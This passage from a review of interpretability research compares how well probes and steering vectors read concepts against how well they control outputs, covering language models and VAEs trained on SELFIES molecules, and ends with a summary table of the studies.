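so the vector works if its own scores favor the target word. The result for "even or odd" illustrates this. The answer was readable for about a quarter of the prompts, but when Billa passed the steering vector through the output matrix, "odd" ranked below 13,000th place, and steering had almost no effect.

This explanation also makes the high correlations less impressive, since the readability and steering scores concern the same single word and depend on the same output matrix. Billa tested only one-token answers, and raising the probability of "Asia" is much easier than rewriting a paragraph without losing its content.

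Several concepts had almost no readability and almost no steering effect, which also raises the correlation, as it would for any two such measures. Among concepts with a readability above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these figures rests on only 10 to 14 concepts. When Billa compared the broader sets of prompts, which differ in format and in the number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not distinguishable from zero.

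The signal-to-noise ratio, which Bhattarai and Alhanai found to be the best predictor of steering strength, measures how well two groups of hidden states separate. It doesn't use the output matrix, so it is a form of readability much closer to a probe's. Its link with steering was consistent across model families and held after they controlled for major confounders. This seems to contradict AxBench, but AxBench compared many methods on the same concepts, while Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Billa, used one method on many attributes. An attribute that stands out clearly in the hidden states can be easier to steer than one that doesn't, even if the direction that reads it best is a poor one for steering it. The rule for attributes also has exceptions, such as appropriateness in the 2024 study.

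### Readable properties of molecules

The studies described so far steered language models. The closest recent comparison for autoencoders comes from chemistry. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained VAEs on about 794,000 molecules written in SELFIES, a notation in which every string of symbols stands for a valid molecule. They then fitted linear probes to predict chemical properties from the latent codes, moved codes along the probes' weights, decoded them and computed the properties of the resulting molecules.

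The experiments compared three models. Two generate all the symbols at once, and the third generates them one after another, as a text decoder does. The table shows results for HBA, a count of the atoms that can accept a hydrogen bond. R² is the share of the variation in the property that the probe explains.

| Model | Strings reconstructed exactly | R² of the probe | Effect of moving the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
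| All at once, linear attention | 99.8% | 0.71 | No change near the start, then sudden jumps |
| All at once, standard attention | 96.1% | 0.76 | Large rise, then a fall |
| One symbol after another | 97.8% | 0.80 | Steady rise |

The probes were nearly as good in the first two models as in the third, but only the third gave usable control. In the first, moving the code along a probe's direction often had no clearer effect than moving it along a random direction. The model with the best reconstruction was again not the best for editing. The third model differs from the others in several ways, including having more layers, so the order of writing may not be the reason it gave usable control.

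In the third model, six properties rose steadily in tests with 50 starting molecules. They included the share of carbon atoms with only single bonds and the tendency to dissolve in fat instead of water. Other properties were readable but hard to control. The probe for the number of rings had an R² of 0.94, higher than for four of the six successful properties, yet its edits were less regular. The probe for an estimate of how hard a molecule is to make had an R² of 0.64, and the estimate responded unstably.

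A latent space can also encode a property without having a single direction for it. A linear probe predicted the number of bridgehead atoms, where rings join in a particular way, with an R² of 0.15, while a small neural network reached 0.79. A path that changes direction as the code moves, like the one in LatentOps, might control such a property, but Elabid and colleagues don't report testing this.

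Some of the probes' success came from the notation. The number of atoms other than hydrogen had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the string, so a probe could do well by estimating length. To check for this, Elabid and colleagues predicted each property from the length, the number of branch and ring symbols and the variety of symbols, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the remainder. For the atom count, R² fell from 0.96 to 0.36 in the model with linear attention and from 0.98 to 0.66 in the one that writes symbols in order.

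They take the steady rise in atom count as a sign that the third model encodes more than string length. The drop to 0.66 rather than 0 supports this, but the edits don't, because a direction that only lengthened the string would also add atoms.

The same check would work for sentences. Polite requests are longer than blunt ones, so a researcher who has found a politeness direction could predict politeness from word count and punctuation, subtract the prediction, and see whether the codes still predict what is left. The researcher would also need to compare the edited sentences at equal length. Text can also stay the same over a long stretch and then jump, as when the GPT-2 sentence vectors decoded to the same review until a step of 2 changed it abruptly.

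Other parts of the result may not carry over to text. A program can compute a molecule's properties exactly, but sentiment needs a judge. Text can also be ungrammatical, while a SELFIES string is always valid. Probe weights also worked better as steering directions here than in AxBench. One possible reason is the VAE's KL penalty, which pushes the codes toward equal variance in every direction. When the variances are equal, the best weights for reading a property point the same way as the average change in the code as the property rises, so reading and steering don't need different directions, as they usually do. A language model's hidden states aren't trained with this penalty.

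### The studies side by side

Directions found without labels can also be interpretable, but the evidence is thin. In one unsupervised study, 5 of 20 trained adapters (small sets of weights added to a model) gave linear, interpretable vectors. With only 20 adapters, the true share could be from about 9% to 49%.

The table lists the main comparisons.

| Study | Measure of interpretability or readability | Measure of control | Result |
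| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, 90 SAEs | How well descriptions predict where features are active | Steering score | τ = 0.298, or about 65% of pairs in agreement |
| Wang and colleagues, after selecting features | The same, averaged over each SAE | Percentage gain in steering score | τ = −0.069, no clear link |
| Arad and colleagues | Whether a feature is active on the words it promotes | Whether amplifying it produces those words | Few features score high on both |
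| Wu and colleagues, AxBench | Detection of a concept in new texts | Steering score | Three equally good detectors scored 0.098, 0.239 and 0.543 |
| von Rütte and colleagues | Accuracy of probes | Strength of the concept in the output, adjusted for fluency | The most accurate probes were not always the best guides |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Separation between two groups of hidden states | Shift in multiple-choice answers | Correlation of 0.76 |
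| Billa | Correct answers read with the model's own output matrix | Rise in the probability of one word | Correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, lower without the concepts near zero |
| Elabid and colleagues | How well linear probes predict chemical properties | Steady change in the decoded molecules | Readable properties in all three models, reliable control in one |
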